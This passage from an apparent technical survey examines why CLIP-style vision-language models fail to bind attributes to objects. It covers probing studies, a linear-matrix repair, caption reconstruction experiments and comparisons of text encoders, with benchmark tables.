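A low bias score on natural colours doesn't prove binding either, since a model could answer "yellow" from the usual colour of lemons without using the picture. Yamada and colleagues found signs of this when they added a transformer that processes CLIP's image and text outputs together and trained it on VQA-v2. On natural colours, the bias score fell from 0.96 to 0.37. But on unnatural colours, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 21.6%, and the model mostly chose colours that weren't in the picture. They concluded that the training had taught the model which colours objects usually have,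 without solving the binding problem.

### The bias in a newer CLIP model

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, repeated the experiment with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an openly available CLIP model larger than OpenAI's. They used captions such as "a red strawberry and another object" and added five other types of attribute:

| Attribute | One object | Two objects, right attribute | Two objects, other object's attribute |
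|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 95.8% | 11.2% | 86.7% |
| Unnatural colour | 100% | 61.9% | 36.1% |
| Part | 35.6% | 9.5% | 60.2% |
| Material or texture | 64.4% | 25.9% | 44.5% |
| Shape | 98.0% | 38.2% | 61.9% |
| Size | 82.0% | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| Temperature | 77.0% | 25.8% | 74.2% |

The bias on natural colours was nearly as strong as in the original experiment. On unnatural colours, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 was right more often than wrong. Neither the leftover-concept explanation nor a pure bag of concepts predicts this. The two studies used different pictures and captions, so the better result may not be due to the encoder. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 predates SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, so the experiment doesn't show whether those models have the same bias.

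Fathi and colleagues compared this model with a "diffusion classifier", which chooses the caption that best helps an image generator predict the noise added to a picture. Both use the same text encoder, so the comparison tests the scoring method. The diffusion classifier named the other object's natural colour less often (64%) and the correct colour more often (21%). This suggests that the scoring method contributes to the bias, though the image generator also learned from different data. For materials, the diffusion classifier had a slightly lower bias score but was right only 7.9% of the time, against 25.9% for OpenCLIP, so a lower bias score can just mean that a model recognises less.

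Some of CLIP's systematic colour errors don't come from associating a colour with an object. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that when either the object or the background was coloured and the other was grey, black or white, CLIP gave the coloured part's colour whether the caption was about the object or the background. When both were coloured, or neither was, CLIP could match each colour to the right part.

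### Co-occurrence and recognition

Associations also affect how well CLIP recognises objects. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on fruit and vegetables. Changing their colours reduced its accuracy from 81% to 51%. For example, a yellow eggplant became more similar to "lemon", even though there was no other object in the image.

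Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often pairs of words occurred together in the captions of LAION-400M, using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for how common each word is. They then used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each combining an ImageNet class with a second concept. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 percentage points more accurate at naming the class in the 5% of pictures whose pairs had the highest PMI than in the 5% whose pairs had the lowest. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger models, falling from 14.8 points for the smallest of four to 13.4 for the largest.

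The image generator might draw unusual pairs less clearly, which would lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to CLIP's training. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The accuracy gap between high-PMI and low-PMI pairs was still 10 points. Fine-tuning on these edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new ones but hardly changed the pattern on the generated pictures.

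Strong associations helped CLIP here but hurt its performance in the lemon experiment. An additive score can explain both results. A companion object raises the right caption's score if its vector overlaps with the vector for the right class. In the lemon experiment, the eggplant instead raises the score of "purple", the wrong answer.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, describe when such help becomes harmful. They split CLIP's score for a class name into contributions from the object, its surroundings and the interaction between them. They assume the interaction contributes little when the combination of object and surroundings is unfamiliar. CLIP then chooses a wrong class if the surroundings favour that class by more than the object favours the right one. They argue that contrastive training strengthens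 the similarity between surroundings and the names of objects that often appear in them.

Qu and Xie found a related pattern in LLaVA, which answers questions using CLIP's image features. LLaVA was more accurate when the words in the question and answer often occurred together in LAION-400M captions, and it tended to answer "Yes" to questions about concepts with high PMI, whatever the correct answer. CLIP may not be the only source of this pattern, because LLaVA's language model also learned from text in which some words often occur together.

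## Is the binding information absent from the embeddings, or only unmatched between image and text?

In simple scenes, the image and text embeddings both contain the binding information, but they encode it in different directions, so it has little effect on their similarity. A linear probe can recover each object's colour from either embedding, and multiplying the text embeddings by a single matrix raises CLIP's accuracy on swapped captions to about 95%. The same method improves attribute binding much less on photographs.

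CLIP's failure on swapped captions has two possible explanations. At least one encoder might discard the information about which colour belongs to which object, in which case only retraining could restore it. Or both encoders might keep that information but represent it in ways that don't match. To test this, Koishigarina and colleagues used three datasets of computer-generated images with two objects per image. CLEVR has shapes in eight colours, and PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE have coloured animals. On all three, CLIP did little better than chance at choosing between the correct and swapped captions.

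They consider this test fairer than one that uses labels for single objects, such as Lewis and colleagues' test. If a picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" may score higher than "yellow sphere" because it partly matches both objects, much as "purple lemon" does. A full caption and its swapped version mention the same concepts, so neither has this advantage.

### Reading each object's colour

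Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object. The probe for cubes, for example, predicts a cube's colour from the embedding of a picture containing it. They trained similar probes on captions and left CLIP's encoders unchanged throughout.

Each test scene paired two objects that had not appeared together in training. For example, a brown cube might appear with a blue sphere in training and with a red cylinder in the test. The brown cube itself had to appear in training, because otherwise the probe could not learn to answer "brown" for a cube.

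| Collection | CLIP, correct or swapped caption | Probe on images | Probe on text | Guessing a colour at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12.5% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12.5% |

The 99% for PUG:SPAR images is the least convincing of these results, because blue animals are always on the left and red ones always on the right, so a probe could infer colour from position. Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut, and the probes still reached 95%. These figures are for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. With two smaller CLIP models, the probes scored 90% to 92% on images from CLEVR and PUG:SPARE, and 99% on the captions.

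### What a bag of words would score

Random guessing is too low a baseline for these probes. A probe that knows only which colours are present can choose between them. In CLEVR, the two objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, and in the other scenes a guess is right half the time:

$$
\frac{1}{8}+\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{9}{16}\approx 56\%.
$$

In PUG:SPARE, the two colours always differ, so probes could not do better than 50% if the embeddings were exact sums of concept vectors.

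As a baseline, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to behave like bags of words. They gave CLIP's encoders new random weights and trained them to predict which colours an input contains, but not which object has which colour. Probes on the resulting CLEVR embeddings scored 66% for images and 85% for text.

Both scores are above 56%, so these encoders kept some information about the pairing, as untrained encoders do, even though their training did not require it.

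The comparison still favours CLIP. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings score 30 points higher than probes on the bag-of-words encoder's, which is good evidence that CLIP's image embeddings contain more binding information than bag-of-words training leaves behind. For text, the gap is only 15 points, so CLIP's perfect score is less impressive than a comparison with the 12.5% baseline suggests.

Even a large gap wouldn't show that CLIP uses the binding information. A probe can give a large weight to whichever direction carries the pairing, but CLIP's score depends on the pairing only if the image and text embeddings both vary with it in the same direction. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found a more general case of unused information, in which removing features specific to images or to text did not harm retrieval between the two, but it did not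 test binding.

### More objects, and searching for a red sphere

Probes are less accurate on scenes with more objects, especially for images. Koishigarina and colleagues made CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects and trained a separate probe for each number of objects. Accuracy on text stayed above 80%, while accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. If a scene contained several cubes, the probe had to name all their colours correctly, so 60% is far better than guessing from the colours present. They suggest that captions are easier because each object has its own words, whereas the image encoder has to separate objects that overlap.

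They also adapted a visual search task that Campbell and colleagues had used with larger models. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contain one red sphere. The red sphere shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres, so only the combination is unique. For each number of objects, they trained a linear classifier on 800 image embeddings and tested it on 100 others. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, for these shapes and a version with coloured letters. CLIP itself did no better than chance at choosing between a caption that mentions a red sphere and one that doesn't, and a classifier trained on embeddings from an untrained encoder also did no better than chance.

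Koishigarina and colleagues take this as evidence that the image embeddings bind colour to shape. But a sum of concept vectors could also solve the task, provided that it counts the concepts. Without a red sphere, there are as many red things as cubes. With one, there is one more red thing than there are cubes. The invented vectors show that a linear classifier can detect this, using blue spheres instead of green ones and leaving out the interaction terms:

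| Object | Concept vector | Colour minus shape |
|---|---|---|
| blue sphere | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| red cube | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| red sphere | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 |

When any number of blue spheres and red cubes are added up, the colour and shape coordinates are equal, and adding a single red sphere makes them differ by 2. Scaling the sum to length one shrinks this difference in crowded scenes but doesn't remove it. The search task therefore rules out an embedding that records only which concepts are present, but not one that counts them. The two-object probes are better evidence, because a scene and its swapped version have the same counts.

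### Matching the two embeddings with a matrix

If image and text embeddings encode the pairing of attributes with objects in different directions, a linear transformation of one embedding might align the two. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with LABCLIP (Linear Attribute Binding CLIP), which replaces the score $u\cdot v$ with $u\cdot Av$, where $u$ is the image embedding, $v$ the text embedding and $A$ a square matrix.

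In the invented example, the embeddings of a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, of its caption and of the swapped caption are

$$
u=(2,0,0,0,0.6),\qquad v_1=(2,0,0,0.6,0),\qquad v_2=(2,0,0,-0.6,0).
$$

The picture has a dot product of 4 with both captions, and a cosine similarity of 4/4.36, or 0.917. A probe could read the pairing from the fourth coordinate of the text or the fifth coordinate of the image, but neither coordinate affects the score because the other embedding has a zero there. The matrix

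$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

moves the fourth coordinate of the text into the fifth. The captions become (2, 0, 0, 0, 0.6) and (2, 0, 0, 0, −0.6), and their similarities with the picture become 1.000 and 0.835.

This repair works only if both embeddings contain the pairing, because no matrix can distinguish two captions, or two scenes, that have the same embedding.

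Koishigarina and colleagues started with the identity matrix and trained it with the contrastive loss, adding the swapped version of each caption to the batch as a negative example. For ViT-L/14, the matrix has about 590,000 parameters, while the model has 428 million. The table compares the results on the test scenes with those of a fully fine-tuned CLIP. "Ranked first" means the correct caption scored highest among all captions in the collection.

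| Collection | Measure | CLIP | With the matrix | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Correct over swapped | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| CLEVR | Ranked first | 36% | 93% | 97% |
| PUG:SPAR | Correct over swapped | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | Ranked first | 9% | 91% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | Correct over swapped | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | Ranked first | 6% | 90% | 100% |

CLIP's 58% on CLEVR is probably due to chance, since the test scenes cover only 19 combinations of objects and CLIP scored 49% on the training scenes. CLIP with the matrix still compares one vector per image with one per caption, so its result also bears on the argument by Kang and colleagues that such a space cannot represent binding.

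The swapped captions were not essential on these datasets. A matrix trained without them also reached 95% on CLEVR, though it reached only 90% on PUG:SPARE, compared with 94% with them. One likely reason is that CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two objects, so an ordinary batch often contains the swapped caption of some picture by chance.

Koishigarina and colleagues also compared the weights of the image probes with those of the text probes. In the invented example, the two probes use different coordinates, so their weights have a cosine similarity of 0 before the repair and 1 after it. For CLIP, the similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR, from 0.18 to 0.78 on PUG:SPAR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE. The low values before the repair fit the idea that the two encoders represent the pairing differently. The rise is less informative, because the matrix learned to match the pairings.

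The matrix also reduced the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding on both animal collections. On CLEVR it moved them slightly further apart, but binding still improved, so the improvement doesn't depend on closing this gap.

### Results on photographs

For photographs, Koishigarina and colleagues trained one matrix for ViT-B/32 on COCO and another on CC3M, a collection of three million captioned pictures from the web. These captions rarely follow a simple adjective-noun pattern, so the researchers made wrong captions by shuffling the nouns and adjectives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used such captions when they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO to make NegCLIP.

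| Test | CLIP | Matrix trained on COCO | Matrix trained on CC3M | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 78% | 81% |
| ARO, word order, Flickr30k | 60% | 84% | 83% | 91% |
| ARO, word order, COCO | 48% | 81% | 73% | 86% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% | 68% | 75% |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 80% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 73% | 81% | 83% | 87% |

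The matrix trained on COCO did about as well as NegCLIP on swaps and relations, although NegCLIP's training adjusted all 151 million weights. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP's encoders already contained the binding information. But the matrix gained only six points on ARO's attributes, the part of the benchmark closest to the experiments with coloured shapes, and NegCLIP gained eight.

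The much larger gains on relations and word order may have little to do with binding. The training used wrong captions such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man". A matrix trained on many such examples could learn to lower the score of odd captions regardless of the image, which would help on ARO, where many wrong captions are odd. SugarCrepe balances its items against this shortcut, so the rise from 62% to 74% on its swaps is better evidence of improved binding.

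Only part of that rise comes from the shuffled captions. A matrix trained on COCO without them scored 69% on SugarCrepe's swaps, so ordinary captions accounted for seven of the twelve points. Since SugarCrepe is based on COCO captions, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with their style. On ARO, the same matrix scored 64% on attributes, about the same as CLIP, and did worse than CLIP on relations and word order.

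The repair also made CLIP worse at naming single objects:

| Zero-shot classification | CLIP | Matrix trained on COCO | Matrix trained on CC3M | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| ImageNet | 56% | 46% | 51% | 53% |

The image embeddings are unchanged, so a linear probe trained to recognise ImageNet classes still scores 75%. The loss comes from the altered text embeddings, which Koishigarina and colleagues suggest have become specialised for binding. Given a COCO caption, CLIP ranked the right picture first 30% of the time. The matrix raised this to 41% when trained on COCO and 34% when trained on CC3M.

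Both matrices scored 31% on What'sUp, a test of spatial reasoning, the same as CLIP. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix on half of What'sUp, with wrong spatial captions as negatives, it scored 54% on the other half. A linear transformation can therefore recover some spatial information, but much less than it recovers about the colours of two simple objects.

### Colour-shape pairs that the matrix has never seen

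The matrix does not learn a general rule for matching colours to shapes. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained it on the scenes of Lewis and colleagues, where some colour-shape pairs, such as the brown cube, never appear in training. It scored 1.29% on those pairs, almost as low as Lewis and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP. The misleading labels in that test help explain why the score is below chance, but the matrix still could not handle new pairs. When Koishigarina and colleagues shuffled the scenes so that every pair appeared in training, it scored 94.3%.

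A matrix can do well on these small collections by matching the objects one at a time. The interaction terms occupy at most 7 × 2 = 14 dimensions for eight colours and three shapes, and at most 77 for PUG:SPARE's eight colours and twelve animals. ViT-L/14's embeddings have 768 dimensions, enough to match each of these directions separately without relating red cubes to red spheres. The interaction terms for MIT-States, which has 115 adjectives and 245 objects, could occupy up to 27,816 dimensions, far more than 768. Matching them with one matrix would require some regularity that many objects share. This may be one reason the repair helps less with photographs.

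Uselis and colleagues, the same three researchers, looked for such a regularity. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene from a list of the objects' colours and shapes, or other concepts. They left some objects out of training and then had the networks predict embeddings for scenes made up only of those objects. Finally, they applied probes trained on real embeddings to the predicted ones:

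| Encoder | Concepts recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |

These are the best results across many network sizes and amounts of training data, and two other kinds of predictor did no better on objects. So the predicted embedding of a new object contained the right concepts but usually not their pairing. CLIP's encoding of "red cube" does not seem to follow in any simple way from its encodings of other red things and other cubes.

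Uselis and colleagues suggest that this is why the two encoders fail to match. If each encoder represents combinations in its own irregular way, nothing makes the two agree on a combination that was rare or absent in training. They acknowledge that the result depends on the predictors they tried, and CLIP may follow a rule those predictors could not learn. But if the encodings are as irregular as they appear, a matrix that matches the pairings for familiar objects may not work for new ones.

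### Who is where in a caption

A separate group found much less information about roles in captions than these experiments found about colours. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, swapped the two nouns in each of 1,280 short captions such as "cat on mat", then trained a linear probe on the text embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. The probe was right 57.4% of the time on new captions, compared with 50% for a probe given only word counts. It scored 55.4% when symmetric relations such as "near" were excluded.

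Garg and Shani regard even this small advantage as an upper limit on what the embedding records about order, because the original caption is usually also the more plausible one. But the test could also underestimate this information. Nothing in a caption marks it as "original", so even if the embedding recorded the roles perfectly, the probe would still have to learn from about a thousand caption pairs which arrangements are typical. The colour probes had a much clearer task, so this result doesn't contradict the findings on colour, but it is a reason not to assume that those findings extend to relations.

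A second experiment, by Garg and Shani, also used word counts as the baseline. They wrote captions of up to five sentences, changed a colour ("red" to "blue") or a relation ("on" to "beneath"), and tested whether a probe trained on the unedited captions could name the new word. For colours, the probe's accuracy above chance with CLIP's embeddings was 94% of its accuracy above chance with word counts, but for relations it was only 19%. The edit changes which words are present, so this does not test binding, but it suggests that the embedding retains little information even about which relation a long caption mentions. When they shortened each caption to the edited sentence, the figure for relations rose to 52%, so much of the loss comes from fitting several sentences into one vector.

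## Is the text encoder where the information is lost?

CLIP's text encoder seems to lose much of the information about relations, counts and negation, but it is not the only reason matching fails. It keeps the colours of simple objects well enough that a linear probe can recover them almost perfectly. Replacing it with a large language model has raised accuracy on swapped captions by less than seven points, and in one case lowered it.

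### From a caption to one vector

CLIP's text encoder updates the vectors of a caption's tokens in twelve transformer layers. Attention lets each position take in information only from itself and earlier positions. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", the vector at "cube" can therefore record that "red" came before it, but the vector at "red" cannot record which noun follows. CLIP gets the caption's embedding from the end-of-caption marker, the only token that comes after all the words, by rescaling its final vector and multiplying it by a matrix.

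Radford and colleagues used left-to-right attention so that they could start from an existing language model or add word prediction to the training, but they did neither for CLIP. Binding is still possible with left-to-right attention, since English puts "red" before "cube" and the encoder can use the earlier word when it processes the later one. The greater risk is that the whole caption has to fit into one vector, taken at the end-of-text marker, while the loss rewards only information that helps to match pictures. In larger models, they made the text encoder wider but not deeper, because CLIP's performance was less sensitive to the text encoder's capacity. They judged performance mainly by zero-shot classification, which hardly tests binding.

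### Reconstructing captions from embeddings

If an embedding kept all the information in a caption, a good enough decoder could reconstruct the caption from it. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained T5-large, a pretrained language model, to do this for several frozen text encoders, using the captions of CC3M without the images. They then tested it on 18,100 new captions, ranging from one object to two objects with two attributes or relations. They paired the nouns at random, producing captions such as "a crab lifting a rhino" that the decoder could not predict from patterns in its training data.

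The table shows how often the decoder reproduced a caption exactly. SBERT is a sentence encoder trained on text alone, and its embeddings have the same number of dimensions as those of CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Type of caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0% | 33.0% | 54.0% |
| an orange cat | 38.2% | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8% | 23.6% | 32.8% |
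| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6% | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2% | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| two cats | 0.3% | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| two cats chasing four dogs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| a cat that is not orange | 18.0% | 10.4% | 32.8% |
| Average without counts and negation | 13.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |

The length of the vector does not explain these failures. Kamath and colleagues also trained a T5 encoder to make its captions recoverable, and the decoder reproduced 92.9% of them from a single vector of 1,024 numbers.

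A low exact-match score does not prove that the embedding lost an object. The decoder reproduced "a cat" less often than "an orange cat" because it tended to add details. For example, it turned "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", which is not an exact match but still includes the tarantula.

Kamath and colleagues also measured binding more directly. For captions in which an attribute has to go with the right object, they took the reconstructions that had all the right words and counted how many had them in the wrong order. The share was 52% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 56% for ViT-L/14, where guessing between the two possible arrangements would give 50%. SBERT, which was never trained with pictures, did only a little better, at 44%. NegCLIP, the version of CLIP fine-tuned with shuffled captions, had the lowest share, at 37%.

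Pretraining on text helped with some kinds of caption but not with this one. With RoBERTa-CLIP, a CLIP model that starts from a pretrained text encoder, the decoder reproduced 44% of captions like "a cat that is not orange". But when it produced the right words, it put them in the wrong order 63% of the time.

### Does recovery predict matching?

To find out whether these losses affect the matching of images and text, Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of COCO photographs with captions that differ in one word. They scored the pairs as in Winoground, where guessing earns the image score and the text score 25% of the time each. For ViT-L/14, the results were:

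| What differs between the captions | Similar captions recovered | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 81.8% | 65% | 85% |
| Verb with one object | 71.6% | 84% | 89% |
| Verb with two objects | 37.2% | 46% | 63% |
| "Before" or "after" | 26.8% | 7% | 30% |
| "On the left" or "on the right" | 28.5% | 4% | 15% |
| "To the left of" or "to the right of" | 4.4% | 4% | 8% |

Kamath and colleagues also applied the decoder to the captions of these photographs. When the decoder got at least one caption of a pair wrong, ViT-L/14 failed on the image score 96% of the time and on the text score 83% of the time. When the decoder got both captions right, ViT-L/14 still failed 59% and 47% of the time, respectively. They conclude that being able to recover a caption appears to be necessary but not sufficient for matching captions to photographs.

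"Necessary" is too strong if it refers to exact recovery. With ViT-B/32, the decoder reproduced only 38% of the captions with one object and one adjective, yet the model earned the text score on 92% of the adjective pairs. The correlation may also arise because words such as "left" and "before" are hard for both encoders to learn from web data, in which case the text encoder's failure would not be the whole reason for the mismatch.

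RoBERTa-CLIP is the clearest evidence that a model can fail to match captions with images even when the captions can be recovered from its text embeddings. The decoder reproduced 92.3% of the captions that place one object on the left or right, so the embeddings usually contained the word "left" or "right", but the model's image score on the corresponding pairs was 1% and its text score was 10%.

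None of these pairs tests binding, because each changes a word instead of swapping two. So the experiment links lost words to failed matches, but it does not show whether CLIP fails on swapped captions because the text encoder has lost the pairing.

### Why colour probes succeed where the decoder fails

The decoder's errors seem to contradict the near-perfect accuracy of the probes that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on captions about coloured shapes and animals. Part of the difference comes from the size of the task. Their probe only has to choose the cube's colour from eight options, while the decoder has to get the whole caption right. If the decoder made five independent choices and got each one right 80% of the time, it would reproduce $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the captions.

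This does not explain the errors in word order, since Kamath and colleagues counted those only when all the words were right. Training probably matters more for those errors. A colour probe is trained and tested on the same objects, colours and sentence pattern, so it can learn to distinguish a red cube from a blue one without learning anything about cats. The decoder learns from web captions and has to apply what it learned to new combinations. Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts CLIP's encoding of a new object from its encodings of familiar ones. Without such a rule, the decoder could fail on "an orange cat and a brown dog" even though a probe trained on those words would succeed.

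The decoder is also biased. Kamath and colleagues point out that T5 might write "a dog chasing a cat" when the caption was "a cat chasing a dog", because the first is more common. In most web captions, the words alone suggest the right arrangement, so training does little to teach the decoder to use weak evidence of order in the embedding.

The two results are therefore compatible. CLIP's text embeddings encode which colour goes with which object for a small set of familiar objects, but a decoder trained on ordinary captions cannot recover such pairings in general. The information may be present even when reconstruction fails, though a successful probe does not prove that it is in a form an image encoder could match for thousands of objects. CLIP's image encoder has to match the text encoder's output for captions of every kind, so in this respect its task is more like the decoder's than the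 probe's.

Both kinds of test find little information about relations, so there is less to reconcile. Garg and Shani's probe could barely distinguish captions such as "cat on mat" from their swapped versions. *Why is Winoground Hard?* reports a similar result for a non-linear probe that had to decide whether a paraphrase, such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen", belonged with the original caption or the swapped one. With CLIP's text encoder, the probe beat chance by about ten percentage points on Winoground items it had not seen.

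In another experiment in the same study, a linear classifier completely separated the paraphrases of a caption from those of its swapped version only 3.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that the information is missing, because each caption had at most 22 paraphrases, and a linear boundary can nearly always separate so few points in a space of several hundred dimensions, even with random labels. The classifier never separated the points when the labels were random, so its settings were probably unsuited to vectors as close together as CLIP's.

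### Grammar inside the text encoder

Dumpala, Arps and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Syntax*, trained a probe to work out a sentence's grammar from the word vectors inside the text encoder, rather than from the encoder's output. For each word, the probe had to find the word it depends on, such as the noun an adjective describes, and name the relation between them. The table gives the percentage of words for which the probe got both right. MiniLM is a small language model, and Sentence-MiniLM is a version trained to produce sentence embeddings. FLAVA's training combines a contrastive loss with filling in hidden words.

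| Text encoder | Before the first layer | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 17.3 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| RoBERTa | 34.5 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| MiniLM | 34.4 | 68.0 | 60.2 |
| Sentence-MiniLM | 34.0 | 57.6 | 22.8 |

CLIP's low score at the last layer is unsurprising. Only the end marker's vector goes into the embedding, so training doesn't constrain the other words' vectors there. Sentence-MiniLM's score also drops sharply at the last layer, which suggests that training a model to produce a single sentence vector has this effect even without images.

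The middle layer is more informative, because later layers still use all its vectors. At that layer, the probe attached adjectives to the right word 41% of the time for CLIP and 80% for RoBERTa. Some of this gap may come from left-to-right attention, since CLIP computes its vector for "red" before "cube" appears. But a CLIP model with an XLM-RoBERTa-type text encoder, which attends in both directions, still scored only 36% at layer 6 and 16% at layer 12. Dumpala and colleagues also found no clear benefit from larger models or more training pairs.

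### Language models as text encoders

If the text encoder were the main obstacle, a better one should largely solve the problem. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders*, tested this with LIFT, a dual encoder whose text side is a large language model adapted for producing embeddings. They froze the language model and trained only the image side, so training with pictures could not make the text encoder discard anything. They also trained a CLIP model on the same data with the same type of image encoder, and compared the two on SugarCrepe:

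| Training captions | Model | Relation replaced | Objects swapped | Attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, from the web | CLIP | 61.2% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| Short, from the web | LIFT | 70.6% | 64.1% | 63.4% |
| Long, machine-written | CLIP | 63.4% | 62.0% | 76.3% |
| Long, machine-written | LIFT | 76.8% | 66.5% | 72.8% |

The language model helped most when a relation was replaced, which changes the words of the caption. The gains on swapped objects were smaller, about 11 of SugarCrepe's 246 items in each case. On swapped attributes, the language model helped with short captions and hurt with long ones. The training captions made a much larger difference, with long captions raising CLIP's accuracy on swapped attributes by 19 points even though the model trained on fewer than half as many examples.

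LIFT does not completely rule out the text encoder as a limit, because the language model's embeddings may also represent swaps poorly. Yang and colleagues found that language models generally did badly as text encoders unless they were trained further to produce embeddings. According to *LLM2CLIP* (2024), this is because the models' raw features don't separate captions well enough.

Other projects have replaced the text encoder, but mainly for purposes other than improving binding. *ProCLIP* (2025) aims to support long captions and several languages, and first trains a language model's embeddings to match those of CLIP's old text encoder. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) uses a LLaMA model with a billion parameters to improve retrieval. Success at these tasks is little evidence of better binding.

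Kamath and colleagues suggested keeping CLIP's text encoder and training it to make captions recoverable. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (Kwon, Min and Sohn, 2025) did this with a loss that is low when a frozen T5 decoder can write another caption of the same picture from the embedding. Adding this loss to fine-tuning on COCO with hard negatives raised the average over five benchmarks from 62.2% to 63.9%, and SugarCrepe from 86.4% to 86.9%. The original CLIP scored 73.2% on SugarCrepe, so nearly all the improvement there came from the rest of the fine-tuning. In the full method, which also pulls paraphrases together, raising the reconstruction weight to 20 times its best value lowered the average from 64.1% to 61.8%, below the 63.8% reached without reconstruction.

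### Limits on the image side

Some failures start with the pictures. Most of the models tested on Winoground had a group score of zero on items with two pictures from the same series. *Winoground* suggests that image encoders may be too weak to tell such similar pictures apart. *Why is Winoground Hard?* identified 38 items in which a deciding detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see. CLIP earned the image score on none of them, compared with 12% of all items. Nearly identical caption embeddings can also lower this score, but the difference suggests that visibility matters.

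The same study tried to help the text side by combining each caption's score with the scores of its paraphrases, which made the competing captions less alike in wording. CLIP's text score went from 27.5% to 27.3% and its image score from 12.0% to 12.3%. The study concludes that the main difficulty is probably relating the text to the image rather than understanding the text.

In crowded scenes, the image embedding is weaker than the text embedding. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes lost more accuracy on images than on captions as the number of objects grew. With only two coloured objects, adding a matrix between the embeddings is enough for CLIP to tell most swapped captions apart, without changing either encoder.

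## Does contrastive training reward encoding who has what?

Contrastive training usually rewards binding only a little, because the loss falls when a model can tell a caption from the others in its batch, and the others rarely contain the same words with the attributes swapped. In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (2025), Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox found that small CLIP models learned binding almost perfectly when their training captions made it useful, but hardly at all when the captions were as incomplete as those on the web.

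### The other captions in the batch

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that contrastive training does little to reward CLIP for learning binding or word order. As in ordinary retrieval tests, the other captions in a batch are usually about different things, so a list of the concepts in an image is enough to find its caption. Encoding that a horse is eating grass would help only if another caption in the batch described grass eating a horse.

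Large training datasets cover many subjects, but they were not designed to contain many similar scenes whose captions use the same words. A model that only recognises concepts can therefore achieve a low loss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that training does little to discourage.

### Retrieval with shuffled words and pictures

Their main evidence comes from retrieval, the task that the contrastive loss trains for. They shuffled the words of the captions in COCO and Flickr30k, or cut each picture into nine patches and shuffled those, and measured how often CLIP ViT-B/32 still ranked the right match first:

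| Change to the test data | COCO, right caption | COCO, right picture | Flickr30k, right caption | Flickr30k, right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 30.1% | 78.4% | 59.1% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0% | 24.4% | 69.0% | 50.1% |
| All words shuffled | 34.1% | 20.5% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| Nine picture patches shuffled | 28.4% | 20.9% | 55.9% | 41.1% |

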